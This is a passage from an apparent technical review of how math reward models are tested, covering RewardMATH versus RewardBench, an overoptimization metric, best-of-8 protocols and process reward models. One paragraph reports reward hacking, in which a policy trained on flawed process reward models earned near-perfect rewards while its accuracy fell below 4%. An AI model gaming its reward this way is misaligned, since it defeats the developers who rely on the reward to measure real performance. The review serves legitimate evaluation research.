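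Kim and colleagues concluded that Oasst has a length bias. This is probably right, but rewriting a solution changes its wording and layout as well as its length. Other reward models had the opposite preference. Against the same wrong solutions, GRM-Gemma-2B scored 66.9% with the human solutions and 98.4% with the rewritten ones. It scored only 42.8% against a wrong solution from a random model, so it had probably been rewarding GPT-4o's polished style. Rewriting the correct solutions therefore removed one cue and introduced another, and a fair test also needs wrong solutions in a similar style.

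Process reward models, which score every step of a solution, were at a disadvantage on the original pairs. ReasonEval-7B scored 14.8% on them but 60.9% when a rewritten solution was paired with a wrong one from a random model. When a human solution skips steps, these models probably score the remaining steps as unjustified.

The way a tester combines the step scores can add its own length bias. If a model gives every step 0.95, the product of the scores is 0.77 for a five-step solution and 0.60 for a ten-step one. Kim and colleagues instead used the geometric mean (the n-th root of the product of n step scores), which is 0.95 in both cases.

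### Overoptimization as a ratio of areas

To judge the test designs, Kim and colleagues needed a measure of how well each reward model really worked. Gao and colleagues had plotted overoptimization as curves, which are awkward to compare across many reward models, so Kim's group condensed them into a single number, γ.

They sampled 1,024 answers to each of the 500 MATH500 problems, let the reward model pick the best of N for increasing N, and recorded the true quality of its picks. They then fitted the formula of Gao and colleagues, x(α − βx), where x is the square root of the KL divergence. Let g(x) be the fitted curve for the reward model being tested and f(x) the curve when the true reward does the picking. Then

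γ = (∫ |f(x) − g(x)| dx) / (∫ f(x) dx)

with both integrals running from x = 0 to the largest value reached, about 2.4 for N = 1,024. The numerator is the area between the curves, and the denominator is the area under the true one.

The group calculated γ with two versions of the true reward. The "oracle" version is based on whether the final answer is correct. The "gold" version uses scores from Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-Qwen-2.5-7B, the process reward model that did best at best-of-64. All values of γ below use the oracle version, which is easier to interpret.

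Both fitted curves start at zero, so they describe improvement over a randomly chosen answer. For example, suppose f(x) = x(0.30 − 0.04x) and g(x) = x(0.15 − 0.05x). Perfect picking improves accuracy by about 49 percentage points at N = 1,024. The reward model's picks improve it by at most 11 points, at around N = 25, and by 7 points at N = 1,024. The areas under the curves are about 0.70 and 0.20, so γ is about 0.71 and the reward model achieves 29% of the possible improvement over the whole range. With a γ near 1, it would achieve almost none of that improvement.

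The name "degree of overoptimization" is a little misleading, because γ measures the shortfall from perfect picking rather than any decline after a peak. A reward model whose picks improved slowly but steadily could have the same γ as one whose picks improved quickly and then got worse.

Calculating γ takes a lot of compute because, with 500 problems and 1,024 answers to each, every reward model has to score 512,000 solutions for each policy. RewardMATH requires scoring fewer than 5,000 solutions. The group therefore looked for a small test whose results would track γ.

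### The sixteen designs

The study covered 14 reward models, nine ordinary ones and five process reward models. Two policies, the math-specialized MetaMATH-Mistral-7B and the general-purpose Llama3-8B-Instruct, generated the answers for γ. For each test design, Kim and colleagues calculated r², the share of the variation in the reward models' γ that a straight-line relation with their test scores accounts for.

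In the table, "rewritten" means a human solution rewritten by GPT-4o, and "random models" means answers picked at random from a pool that ranged from GPT-4o to Gemma 7B. "All" means every correct solution had to outscore every wrong one, and "pairs" means the share of correct-wrong pairs in which the correct solution scored higher.

| Correct solution | Wrong solution | Scoring | r² with γ, Mistral | r² with γ, Llama |
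|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Unaligned GPT-4 | 1 vs 1 | 0.032 | 0.010 |
| Human | Gemma 2 27B | 1 vs 1 | 0.117 | 0.102 |
| Human | Qwen1.5 7B | 1 vs 1 | 0.285 | 0.218 |
| Human | Random model | 1 vs 1 | 0.252 | 0.216 |
| Rewritten | Unaligned GPT-4 | 1 vs 1 | 0.179 | 0.117 |
| Rewritten | Gemma 2 27B | 1 vs 1 | 0.497 | 0.399 |
| Rewritten | Qwen1.5 7B | 1 vs 1 | 0.683 | 0.453 |
| Rewritten | Random model | 1 vs 1 | 0.820 | 0.601 |
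| Rewritten | GPT-4o in three styles | 1 vs 3, all | 0.214 | 0.068 |
| Rewritten | Three random models | 1 vs 3, all | 0.915 | 0.740 |
| GPT-4o in three styles | GPT-4o in three styles | 3 vs 3, pairs | 0.408 | 0.318 |
| GPT-4o in three styles | Three random models | 3 vs 3, pairs | 0.678 | 0.687 |
| Rewritten | Nine random models | 1 vs 9, all | 0.936 | 0.804 |
| Rewritten | Nine random models | 1 vs 9, pairs | 0.854 | 0.637 |
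| Three random models | Three random models | 3 vs 3, all | 0.943 | 0.841 |
| Three random models | Three random models | 3 vs 3, pairs | 0.892 | 0.711 |

The top row is the RewardBench design, and its scores explain almost none of the variation in γ. Replacing only the wrong solutions with answers from random models raises r² on the Mistral policy to 0.252, and rewriting only the correct solutions raises it to 0.179. Doing both raises it to 0.820, still with one pair per problem, so most of the improvement came from making the two solutions look alike rather than from adding more solutions.

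Each additional wrong solution helped less. The r² was 0.915 with three wrong solutions and 0.936 with nine, the RewardMATH design. Three per problem may be enough for a team building its own test.

The wrong solutions should come from several models. When they all came from one model, r² with rewritten correct solutions ranged from 0.497 to 0.752, depending on which of four models supplied them. A developer who picks one model can't know in advance whether it is a good choice. Selecting wrong solutions at random from several models gave much more stable results, and a different random seed changed r² from 0.820 to 0.819.

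Restyling the same solution was less useful than including different solutions. RM-Bench, another 2024 benchmark, presents each correct and each wrong answer in concise, detailed and formatted versions. For the perfect-cube problem, the three wrong versions make the same mistake and answer 450, while wrong solutions from three other models answer 120, 225 and 3. A reward model that misses the mistake in one RM-Bench version is likely to miss it in all three, so the extra comparisons add little.

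The group checked whether length differences between the styles caused RM-Bench's weak result. When they compared only solutions in the same style, r² fell from 0.408 to 0.340, so the length differences don't explain it. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues used rewording for a different purpose, to test whether high benchmark scores were partly due to overfitting. They transformed reward models' inputs in ways that should leave the ranking unchanged.

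RewardMATH still has a weakness that the three-against-three designs avoid. Its correct solutions all come from GPT-4 and its wrong ones from many models, so a reward model can score somewhat higher by recognizing GPT-4's style. Taking both kinds of solution from randomly chosen models removes this cue. The effect on r² was small for the Mistral policy (0.943 against 0.936) and somewhat larger for Llama (0.841 against 0.804).

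Requiring the correct solutions to beat all the wrong ones tracked γ better than counting correctly ranked pairs, as expected, since γ comes from best-of-N sampling. The three-against-three designs are the better evidence for this, because the published scores for the one-against-nine "pairs" design look more like mean reciprocal ranks than pair accuracies. Internlm2-7b-reward scores 55.2 in that design, but it beats a single random wrong solution 75.1% of the time, and the average over nine such comparisons should also be about 75%.

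### Does a better design predict best-of-64 and PPO?

γ and best-of-64 accuracy on MATH500 both come from sampling the same policy on the same problems, so it would be strange if they did not agree. Two other checks are more independent. The group ran best-of-64 on 390 translated problems from the Gaokao, China's college entrance exam, and also trained policies with PPO.

The PPO training made two passes over 30,000 problems from MetaMATH, a math training set. Ten of the reward models trained the Mistral policy and nine trained the Llama policy. Process reward models need solutions split into steps, and it was too hard to make Llama format its output that way.

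The table gives the results for the Mistral policy, in percent except for γ. An asterisk marks a process reward model.

| Reward model | RewardBench design | One random wrong solution | Nine random wrong solutions | γ | Best-of-64, MATH500 | Best-of-64, Gaokao | PPO, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-Qwen-2.5-7B* | 79.9 | 86.1 | 55.1 | 0.42 | 56.2 | 28.2 | 29.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B* | 66.4 | 88.9 | 59.4 | 0.46 | 52.8 | 22.3 | 30.2 |
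| Internlm2-7b-reward | 94.9 | 75.1 | 37.3 | 0.60 | 46.0 | 20.8 | 29.4 |
| Internlm2-20b-reward | 95.1 | 74.1 | 34.0 | 0.66 | 41.6 | 18.4 | – |
| GRM-llama3-8B | 89.3 | 68.9 | 24.4 | 0.74 | 39.6 | 16.7 | 28.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 97.8 | 68.9 | 20.1 | 0.75 | 39.4 | 14.6 | 28.8 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 98.7 | 67.5 | 20.5 | 0.78 | 37.8 | 13.3 | 27.2 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B* | 81.4 | 48.2 | 15.7 | 0.76 | 37.4 | 13.8 | – |
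| ReasonEval-7B* | 14.8 | 60.9 | 20.3 | 0.77 | 37.0 | 13.1 | – |
| Eurus-RM-7b | 79.9 | 62.6 | 17.0 | 0.80 | 35.6 | 12.6 | 29.2 |
| Llemma-7b-PRM* | 29.1 | 59.1 | 16.4 | 0.89 | 32.2 | 10.5 | 27.4 |
| Beaver-7b-v2.0-reward | 60.4 | 48.0 | 7.2 | 0.97 | 29.6 | 11.8 | 26.8 |
| GRM-Gemma-2B | 66.9 | 42.8 | 5.0 | 0.92 | 29.6 | 13.6 | – |
| Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b | 95.1 | 50.6 | 7.0 | 0.99 | 26.2 | 8.2 | 26.0 |

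A team that relied on the RewardBench design would have chosen ArmoRM, which scored 37.8% at best-of-64. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 32 points lower than ArmoRM on that design but reached 52.8% at best-of-64. Oasst was last on all three practical measures.

Calculating r² from these scores, and from those for the three-against-three designs, gives the following figures.

| Test design | Best-of-64, MATH500 | Best-of-64, Gaokao | PPO, MATH500 |
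|---|---|---|---|
| Human vs unaligned GPT-4 (RewardBench) | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Rewritten vs nine random models (RewardMATH) | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Three vs three random models, all | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Three vs three random models, pairs | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

The RewardBench design's figure of 0.03 depends heavily on which reward models are in the sample. It rises to 0.31 among the nine ordinary reward models, and to 0.76 when Oasst is also removed. Removing an outlier after seeing the results makes any test look better, but here it shows that the design ranked eight ordinary reward models reasonably well and badly misranked Oasst and the process reward models. A developer can't tell from the leaderboard which other entries are misranked as badly as Oasst. RewardMATH's r² with best-of-64 on MATH500 stays between 0.92 and 0.94 in all three groups.

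### The weaker evidence on PPO

Of the sixteen designs, the one that tracked γ most closely on the Mistral policy used three correct and three wrong solutions and required every correct one to win. Its r² with PPO results was 0.74. Counting pairs over the same solutions predicted PPO results better, with an r² of 0.83, despite a weaker relation with γ. Kim and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. They advise benchmark builders to use γ as a check and not as the goal.

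The advice is sensible, but a simpler explanation is enough. PPO learns from the scores of good, mediocre and bad answers, and counting correctly ordered pairs covers more of that range than a rule under which one misplaced answer can mean failure. γ comes from best-of-N sampling, so a test that matches it closely probably measures how well a reward model works for best-of-N.

The difference between 0.74 and 0.83 is also too small to be strong evidence. The comparison uses only ten reward models, so the plausible range for an r² of 0.74 is roughly 0.3 to 0.9. The PPO results range only from 26.0% to 30.2%. The standard error at 28% accuracy on 500 problems is 2 points, so many of the differences between the trained policies could be noise. Internlm2-7b-reward and the Skywork process reward model are 10 points apart at best-of-64, but their PPO policies both scored 29.4%.

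Longer training might have separated the reward models more, and might also have changed their ranking. The two best reward models at best-of-64 were process reward models. *Reward Under Attack* tested leading models of this type in 2026 and found that they often missed deliberately corrupted reasoning. A policy trained on their scores earned nearly perfect rewards with math accuracy below 4%.

### Code, safety and larger models

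Kim and colleagues also tried their approach outside math, with the nine ordinary reward models and Llama3-8B-Instruct as the policy. For each prompt, they collected three good and three bad answers, drawn from five language models for code and nine for safety. They scored each reward model by the share of pairs it ordered correctly, then compared these scores with best-of-16 results on other prompts. For code they used MBPP+, a set of programming problems with automatic tests. For safety they used 200 prompts from WildGuardTest, half of them harmful, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether the policy had complied or refused.

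For code, the new design predicted best-of-16 results better than RewardBench or RM-Bench. For safety, its r² was not statistically significant. Its rank correlation, which compares only the order of the reward models, was above 0.6, but with nine models the usual threshold for significance is about 0.7. RM-Bench had a strong negative correlation on safety, so the reward models it ranked higher tended to produce worse safety behavior. Kim and colleagues attribute the unstable safety results to the AI judge. The small number of prompts probably contributed too.

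All the reward models in the study had 20 billion parameters or fewer, and both policies had 7 or 8 billion. Kim and colleagues lacked the computing resources to test larger models. Many of the wrong solutions also came from models that were already weak in 2025, such as Gemma 7B and GPT-3.5. A stronger policy probably makes subtler mistakes, so a team using this design today should collect wrong solutions from models about as capable as its own.

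## Best-of-8 tests on math at Qwen and Nvidia

Labs that build math models often skip pairwise tests and choose reward models by running best-of-N. In 2024, Qwen, Alibaba's language model team, published a version with eight answers per problem, and Nvidia turned it into a benchmark a few months later.

### The Qwen2.5-Math protocol

In *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe math models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters and a reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B. To train the reward model, they collected 618,000 English and Chinese problems and sampled six solutions to each. A program marked each solution right or wrong by comparing its final answer with the reference answer, and the team dropped problems whose solutions were all right or all wrong. A problem with k correct solutions yields k × (6 − k) pairs of one correct and one wrong solution, and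 the training loss is the usual pairwise loss averaged over those pairs.

The main English test uses seven datasets: GSM8K, MATH, Minerva Math (undergraduate science and math), GaoKao 2023 En (translated exam questions), OlympiadBench, College Math and MMLU STEM (multiple-choice science questions). The policy writes eight solutions to each problem. Its prompt contains five worked examples for multiple-choice questions and none for other questions. The reward model picks one of the eight solutions, and a program checks that solution's final answer. Yang and colleagues average the resulting accuracy, rm@8, over the seven datasets, weighting each equally.

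| Policy | One answer | Majority vote of 8 | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 56.9% | 60.6% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 62.9% | 66.2% | 68.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | 68.2% | 70.2% | 70.8% |

The single answers come from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. Yang and colleagues concluded that their reward model was substantially better than majority vote on almost all benchmarks and models. That is fair for the smaller policies, but with the 72B policy the reward model leads by only 0.6 points. On MMLU STEM, its picks from the 72B policy were 80.1% correct, compared with 84.9% for majority vote and 80.8% for a single greedy answer.

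Yang and colleagues compared their reward model only with the vote and with single answers. Their results show that it was useful, but not whether a free reward model from the leaderboard would have done as well.

### Nvidia's pool of 64 answers

Nvidia's *AceMath* fills that gap with a benchmark called AceMath-RewardBench, which uses the same seven datasets but replaces the full MATH set with the 500-problem sample. Eight language models (two Qwen2.5-Math models, two Qwen2-Math models, two Llama 3.1 models, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct and Mathstral-7B) each wrote eight solutions to every problem. For each problem, the tester draws eight of the 64 solutions at random, has the reward model choose one and checks whether it is correct. The published score is the average over 100 random seeds.

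The repetition removes most of the random variation from which eight solutions are drawn. The subset formula from *WebGPT* would remove all of it by averaging over all 4.4 billion possible draws. Repetition doesn't reduce the variation from the choice of problems, which leaves a standard error of up to about 0.7 points on the average, given the sizes of the seven datasets. Minerva Math contributes a good deal of this error because its 272 problems count as much as GSM8K's 1,319.

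The table shows the best-of-8 results alongside those from the two pairwise tests in the previous sections. The pairwise figures for Skywork-Reward-Llama come from Kim and colleagues, and all other figures come from *AceMath*.

| Reward model | RewardBench math pairs | RewardMATH | Best-of-8, MATH500 | Best-of-8, average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@8 (upper limit) | – | – | 91.8% | 77.2% |
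| AceMath-72B-RM | 97.1% | 68.9% | 86.7% | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | 96.0% | 68.5% | 86.6% | 68.5% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 92.6% | 57.8% | 85.5% | 67.4% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-Qwen-2.5-7B | 78.5% | 51.3% | 86.6% | 66.2% |
| Majority vote | – | – | 83.1% | 65.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | – | – | 74.9% | 62.8% |
| Internlm2-7b-reward | 94.9% | 37.3% | 79.0% | 62.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 97.8% | 20.1% | 74.2% | 62.3% |
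| Internlm2-20b-reward | 95.1% | 34.0% | 76.5% | 61.3% |

The four reward models that did worse than a vote among the eight answers are general-purpose ones, which Nvidia included because they ranked near the top of RewardBench. They still appear to have beaten random picks, which would be right about 55% of the time, judging by the eight policies' published single-answer scores. All four reward models that beat the vote are math-specific.

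Both groups include reward models that score 95% or more on RewardBench's math pairs. Across the seven reward models with complete rows, the best-of-8 average has a correlation of about −0.1 with those scores and 0.94 with RewardMATH scores. This supports the Yonsei group's argument with a different set of policies and six additional datasets, though seven models are a small sample.

Mixing eight policies was meant to keep any one policy's style from biasing the result, but it also lets a reward model score well by recognizing which policy wrote a solution. Suppose a reward model ignored the math and always picked a solution from the strongest policy present. Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct appears in 68% of random draws, and one of the next two strongest policies appears in nearly all the others. Going by the published single-answer scores, this rule would be right about 67% of the time, which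 beats the vote and nearly matches AceMath-7B-RM. No real reward model recognizes sources that reliably, but some of the score could come from telling strong policies from weak ones, which doesn't help when all the answers come from one policy.

Nvidia also had some advantages on its own benchmark. It trained its reward models on solutions from at least four of the eight policies. The team had noticed that the five worked examples in the MMLU prompt led to short, simple solutions, so it added 2,000 multiple-choice problems with solutions in that style to the training data. AceMath-72B-RM has its largest lead over Qwen's reward model on MMLU STEM, 87.0% to 84.2%. Without that dataset, its average lead falls from 1.1 points to 0.8.

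This was sensible for Nvidia, which needed the reward model to pick among answers from its own policies. When AceMath-7B-Instruct generated all the answers, AceMath-72B-RM beat Qwen's reward model at every N from 8 to 128. The margin grew with N, and AceMath-72B-RM's accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.4%. A team using a different policy can't assume it would see the same ranking.

### Other teams that tried leaderboard leaders

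Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Broken Compass*, ran best-of-10 on MATH500 with four policies and four reward models, including ArmoRM and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. For most policies, the best-of-10 picks were less than 5 points better than the vote. For Qwen2.5-3B, all four reward models did worse than the vote. They used best-of-N accuracy to choose the best ordinary reward model and the best process reward model for their later experiments.

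*Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs* (Dokmeci, Wu and colleagues, 2025), from Together AI and several universities, used a different test to choose a reward model for building preference pairs. The team took candidates from the top of RewardBench. A policy answered all 1,319 GSM8K test problems, and each reward model scored the policy's answer and the dataset's reference solution. The team counted an error when a wrong answer outscored the reference.

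They divided the number of errors by all 1,319 problems, including those the policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had answered correctly, where no error was possible. The last two columns below show their counts divided by the number of wrong and correct answers instead.

| Reward model | Published error rate | Wrong answers scored above the reference | Correct answers scored above the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
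| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 12.2% | 67% | 97% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 5.2% | 32% | 49% |
| URM-LLama-3.1-8B | 3.4% | 20% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 3.3% | 20% | 63% |

An error rate of 12% is less tolerable than it sounds, because the first Skywork model scored two-thirds of the wrong answers above a correct solution, which is worse than guessing. It also scored 97% of the correct answers above the reference, so it seems to have rewarded the policy's way of writing over the dataset's short solutions. This test therefore has much the same weakness as RewardBench's math pairs, and a reward model that fails it might still choose well among eight answers from one policy.

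The published rates can also mislead in the other direction. URM scored only 13% of Mistral 7B's 752 wrong answers above the reference, compared with 20% of Llama's wrong answers. But Dokmeci and colleagues wrote that URM struggled more with Mistral's answers, on which its published error rate was 7.2%.

They chose the Nemotron model, which made 43 errors on Llama's answers, compared with 45 for URM. That difference is negligible, and the two models apparently weren't even scoring the same answers, since URM's results list 1,166 correct answers from one Gemma policy and Nemotron's list 934. The paper doesn't give the candidates' RewardBench scores. It also doesn't report any policy trained with the rejected reward models, so we can't tell how much the choice mattered.

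### Process reward models against a majority vote

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) on the Qwen team tested process reward models with the team's own protocol and came to doubt the protocol, as they report in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They scored each solution by multiplying its step scores and ran best-of-8 with two policies.

| Picking method | 7B policy | 72B policy |
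|---|---|---|
| Pass@8 (upper limit) | 74.7% | 77.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B* | 69.3% | 70.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | 68.9% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B* | 67.6% | 69.9% |
| Majority vote | 66.2% | 70.2% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B* | 64.9% | 69.3% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B* | 64.8% | 69.2% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B* | 64.2% | 69.4% |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B* | 64.2% | 68.8% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B* | 64.2% | 68.1% |
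| EurusPRM-Stage2* | 62.0% | 67.7% |
| EurusPRM-Stage1* | 61.6% | 67.7% |

An asterisk marks a process reward model. All seven process reward models from outside Qwen scored below the vote with both policies. With the 72B policy, Math-Shepherd and the two Eurus models did no better than the 68.2% that Yang and colleagues reported for a single greedy answer, so generating and scoring eight solutions did not improve accuracy.

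Many of these models are trained on data labelled in the same way. Because human labelling is expensive, the developer has a language model finish a partial solution several times and counts how often it reaches the right final answer. In Qwen's version, a step counted as correct if any of eight completions succeeded. But a language model can recover from a bad step or fail after a good one, so the label measures the chance of success from that point rather than whether the step is right.

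To compare labelling methods, Zhang and colleagues trained process reward models on labels from completions, a language model judge, and people. They tested the reward models at best-of-8 and on ProcessBench, where a model has to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognize that there is none.

| Source of step labels | Training solutions | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
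| Completions | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two tests rank the methods in opposite order, but the best-of-8 scores span only 1 point, which could easily be noise, while the ProcessBench scores span 16 points. A cautious reading is that best-of-8 could not detect a large difference in the ability to find errors.

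The Qwen team trained its final process reward models only on solutions where the completions and the judge agreed about the location of the error, and these models did well on both tests. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B and the ordinary reward model Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B have best-of-8 scores within half a point of each other with both policies, but their ProcessBench scores are 78.3 and 38.9. The ordinary model's low score is unsurprising because it was never trained to judge single steps, but a team that needed to find errors could not have told the two models apart by their best-of-8 scores.

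### Right answers from wrong steps

The reason is that the test checks only the final answer. Suppose a policy writes eight solutions, and the only one with the right answer contains two mistakes that cancel out. A reward model that detects the mistakes will give this solution a low score and pick another, which counts as a failure, while a reward model that misses them may pick it and be marked correct.

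Zhang and colleagues had people check solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct that reached the right answer, and a substantial share contained errors in the steps. The share was larger for harder problems, so using a harder test set would probably make the problem worse.

ProcessBench includes 521 solutions of this kind. By the published average, Skywork-PRM-7B found the error in 27.8% of them, but that average gives the seven GSM8K solutions the same total weight as the 259 from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. When every solution counts equally, Skywork-PRM-7B found the error in about 17% and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B in about 66%.

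Selecting models by best-of-N may also lead developers to choose models that mainly judge the final answer. Four of the open process reward models gave the last step their lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. The last step usually states the answer, and the lowest score has a large influence on the product of the step scores, so these models were behaving much like ordinary reward models.

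*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports experiments that changed the reward model's input. Deleting the question had only a minor effect on best-of-N results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, while shuffling the questions did the most damage. A reward model can apparently get a good best-of-N score largely by checking whether a solution is internally coherent.

How much faulty steps matter depends on how the solutions are used. They don't affect someone who only wants the final answer. But a tutoring service would be showing students bad arguments, and a lab that trains its next policy on the selected solutions would be teaching it to write them.

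### How the test's settings change the ranking

The choice of policy affects the ranking most. In the main comparison by Li and colleagues on MATH problems, with Qwen2.5-3B as the policy, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 65%, the vote 64% and the Skywork-o1 process reward model 61%. With Llama-3.1-8B as the policy, the order reversed, and the process model scored 62%, the vote 57% and the ordinary reward model 47%. A team that tested with one policy and deployed the other would have chosen the wrong reward model, and if it deployed Llama, it would have scored 10 points below the vote.

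Li and colleagues sorted problems into five difficulty levels by how often the policy solved them in ten tries, then sampled 32 answers to each. Majority vote beat the reward models on the easy levels and lost to them on the hard ones. When most samples are correct, majority vote already picks the right answer, so a reward model can improve almost nothing. On hard problems, a shared mistake can often be more common than the right answer. The average over a test set therefore depends on its mix of easy and hard problems.

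Easy datasets also barely separate reward models. On GSM8K, the scores in Nvidia's benchmark ran only from 95.1% to 97.2%, and pass@8 was 98.9%. The pass@8 of 96.2% on MMLU STEM does not show that the policies could solve nearly all the questions, because eight random guesses at a question with four options include the right one 90% of the time.

A larger N tests a smaller part of the score range. The best-of-N formula implies that half of all picks come from the top 8% of a policy's scores when N is 8, the top 1% when N is 64 and the top 0.3% when N is 256. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) showed that if two reward models differ only in the top 0.1% of their scores, their best-of-8 accuracies can differ by at most 0.8 points, but their best-of-256 accuracies can differ by up to 23 points.

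In practice, math seems fairly safe from such failures. Gui and colleagues sampled 256 answers per problem from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH500 and GSM8K and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models received both the question and the answer, there was no statistically reliable decline in accuracy at any N up to 256. In a second test, on public sets of 32 answers per prompt, the few failures were all in code.

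Li and colleagues conclude, more pessimistically, that reward models get worse at telling right from wrong as N grows. Part of their evidence is a count of how often a larger N changed a correct pick to a wrong one, but accuracy also depends on changes from wrong to correct, which the count leaves out. Their more useful finding is that the top-scoring wrong answer to a problem had usually come up fewer than five times among the samples. This suggests adding up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer and picking the answer with the highest total. With the ordinary Skywork model, this kind of weighted vote raised accuracy from 65% to 67% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 47% to 53% for Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama result was still below the plain vote.

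At large N, some published rankings depend on very few problems. In Zhang and colleagues' best-of-64 test, Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B averages 60.5% across six datasets and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B averages 59.2%. One of the datasets is the 2024 AIME, which has 30 problems. The first model chose a correct answer on 11 of them and the second on 7. Without the AIME, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B leads by about 1 point.

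Several smaller choices can also decide a close comparison:

- Sampling temperature, which controls how varied the policy's answers are. Li and colleagues found that best-of-N accuracy fell steadily as they raised it, while the vote held up until about 0.9.
- The rule for combining step scores. With the 7B policy, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 67.6% with the product of the step scores but 66.1% with the last step score alone, which is just below the vote.
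- Answer extraction. A program has to find the final answer and recognize that 1/2 and 0.5 are the same. If it fails, a correct pick counts as wrong, and the vote suffers too, because equal answers in different formats split their votes.

Contamination could also affect the ranking. The Decoder reported that researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, and it reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. All four reward models that beat the vote in Nvidia's benchmark build on Qwen2.5 models, so their MATH500 results may partly reflect earlier exposure to the problems. They also lead on OlympiadBench and GaoKao 2023 En, so memorization is unlikely to explain their whole advantage.

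### If a program can check the answer

A skeptic could object that these tests all use tasks where reward models are needed least. Best-of-N accuracy is easy to measure on math because a program can compare the final answer with an answer key. But a developer with a key can use the same program to filter training data or reward a policy, without a reward model. Developers do need a reward model for tasks such as essays and open-ended advice, but they can't run this test on them because there is no answer key.

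One reply is that answer keys exist for training and test problems but not for the questions users ask. A system that writes eight solutions to a new problem has to choose among them, and rm@8 measures how well it would choose. Developers face the same difficulty when they generate new training problems. Yang and colleagues generated many without reference answers, used a weighted vote to guess each answer, and kept the solutions with the highest reward model scores. The lack of keys is a good reason to run the test, but rm@8 should be compared with voting, which needs no key either.

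A second reply is that a reward model can add something even when a key exists. In reinforcement learning, Yang and colleagues combined the two signals:

reward = σ(0.5 × m) + (v − 1)

Here m is the reward model's score, σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and v is 1 if the program accepts the final answer and 0 if it does not. Correct solutions get between 0 and 1, and wrong ones between −1 and 0. For example, a correct solution with a score of −2 gets 0.27, while a wrong one with a score of 2 gets −0.27. A wrong solution therefore never ranks above a correct one, and the reward model's score only determines the order within each group.

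This answers the objection to reward models better than the objection to the test. Best-of-8 accuracy measures whether a reward model separates correct solutions from wrong ones, which the program already does in the formula. It doesn't measure how well the model ranks two correct solutions. Yang and colleagues also reported no training run with the program's check alone, so the size of the reward model's contribution is unknown.

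Nvidia's team found that the checking program sometimes marked correct answers as wrong because of their format, which put mislabelled examples into the reward model's training data. To reduce the problem, the team ranked the candidates with Qwen's reward model and sampled wrong answers from the low end, where correct solutions were less likely to appear. This raised the 7B reward model's best-of-8 average from 67.1% to 67.4%, a difference too small to be sure of.

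Success on math may not carry over to open-ended requests. Frick and colleagues tested whether it does by comparing math results with human votes. A team that wants a reward model for writing or advice has no reason to rely on rm@8 alone.

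## Skywork-Reward, a leaderboard leader retested

Two of the reward models that lost to a majority vote in Nvidia's benchmark come from Skywork AI, part of the Chinese technology company Kunlun. In October 2024, Skywork's reward models held first and seventh place on RewardBench. They are a useful case because Skywork published the training data, other researchers tested the models repeatedly, and the developers later reported that high RewardBench scores often did not carry over.

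### How Skywork trained the 2024 models

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, wanted to show that a small, carefully chosen set of preference pairs could beat a large one. They gathered 378,000 public pairs, kept about 82,000, and used those to train two reward models with the usual pairwise loss, one starting from Gemma 2 27B and the other from Llama 3.1 8B.

Almost three-quarters of the pairs came from Magpie, a family of datasets in which a chat model receives an empty prompt template and makes up the user's request. Llama 3 and 3.1 models wrote the requests and five answers to each. ArmoRM, the RewardBench leader of mid-2024, scored the answers. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. Liu, Zeng and colleagues then used ArmoRM's scores to decide which pairs to keep, taking the top 30% in math and in coding and the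 top 10% elsewhere. Much of Skywork-Reward's training signal therefore came from ArmoRM. People labelled only about 17% of the final set.

The 27B model scored 93.8 on RewardBench and the 8B model 92.5, as plain averages of the four main sections. The same 27B Gemma model scored only 88.1 when trained instead on Preference 700K, a public mixture of 700,000 pairs. Most of the difference was in Chat Hard, where the model scored 91.4% with Skywork's data and 71.7% with Preference 700K. OffsetBias, one of Skywork's smaller sources, probably helped on Chat Hard because its rejected answers look polished but contain specific mistakes, much like those in that section.

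### The overlap with RewardBench

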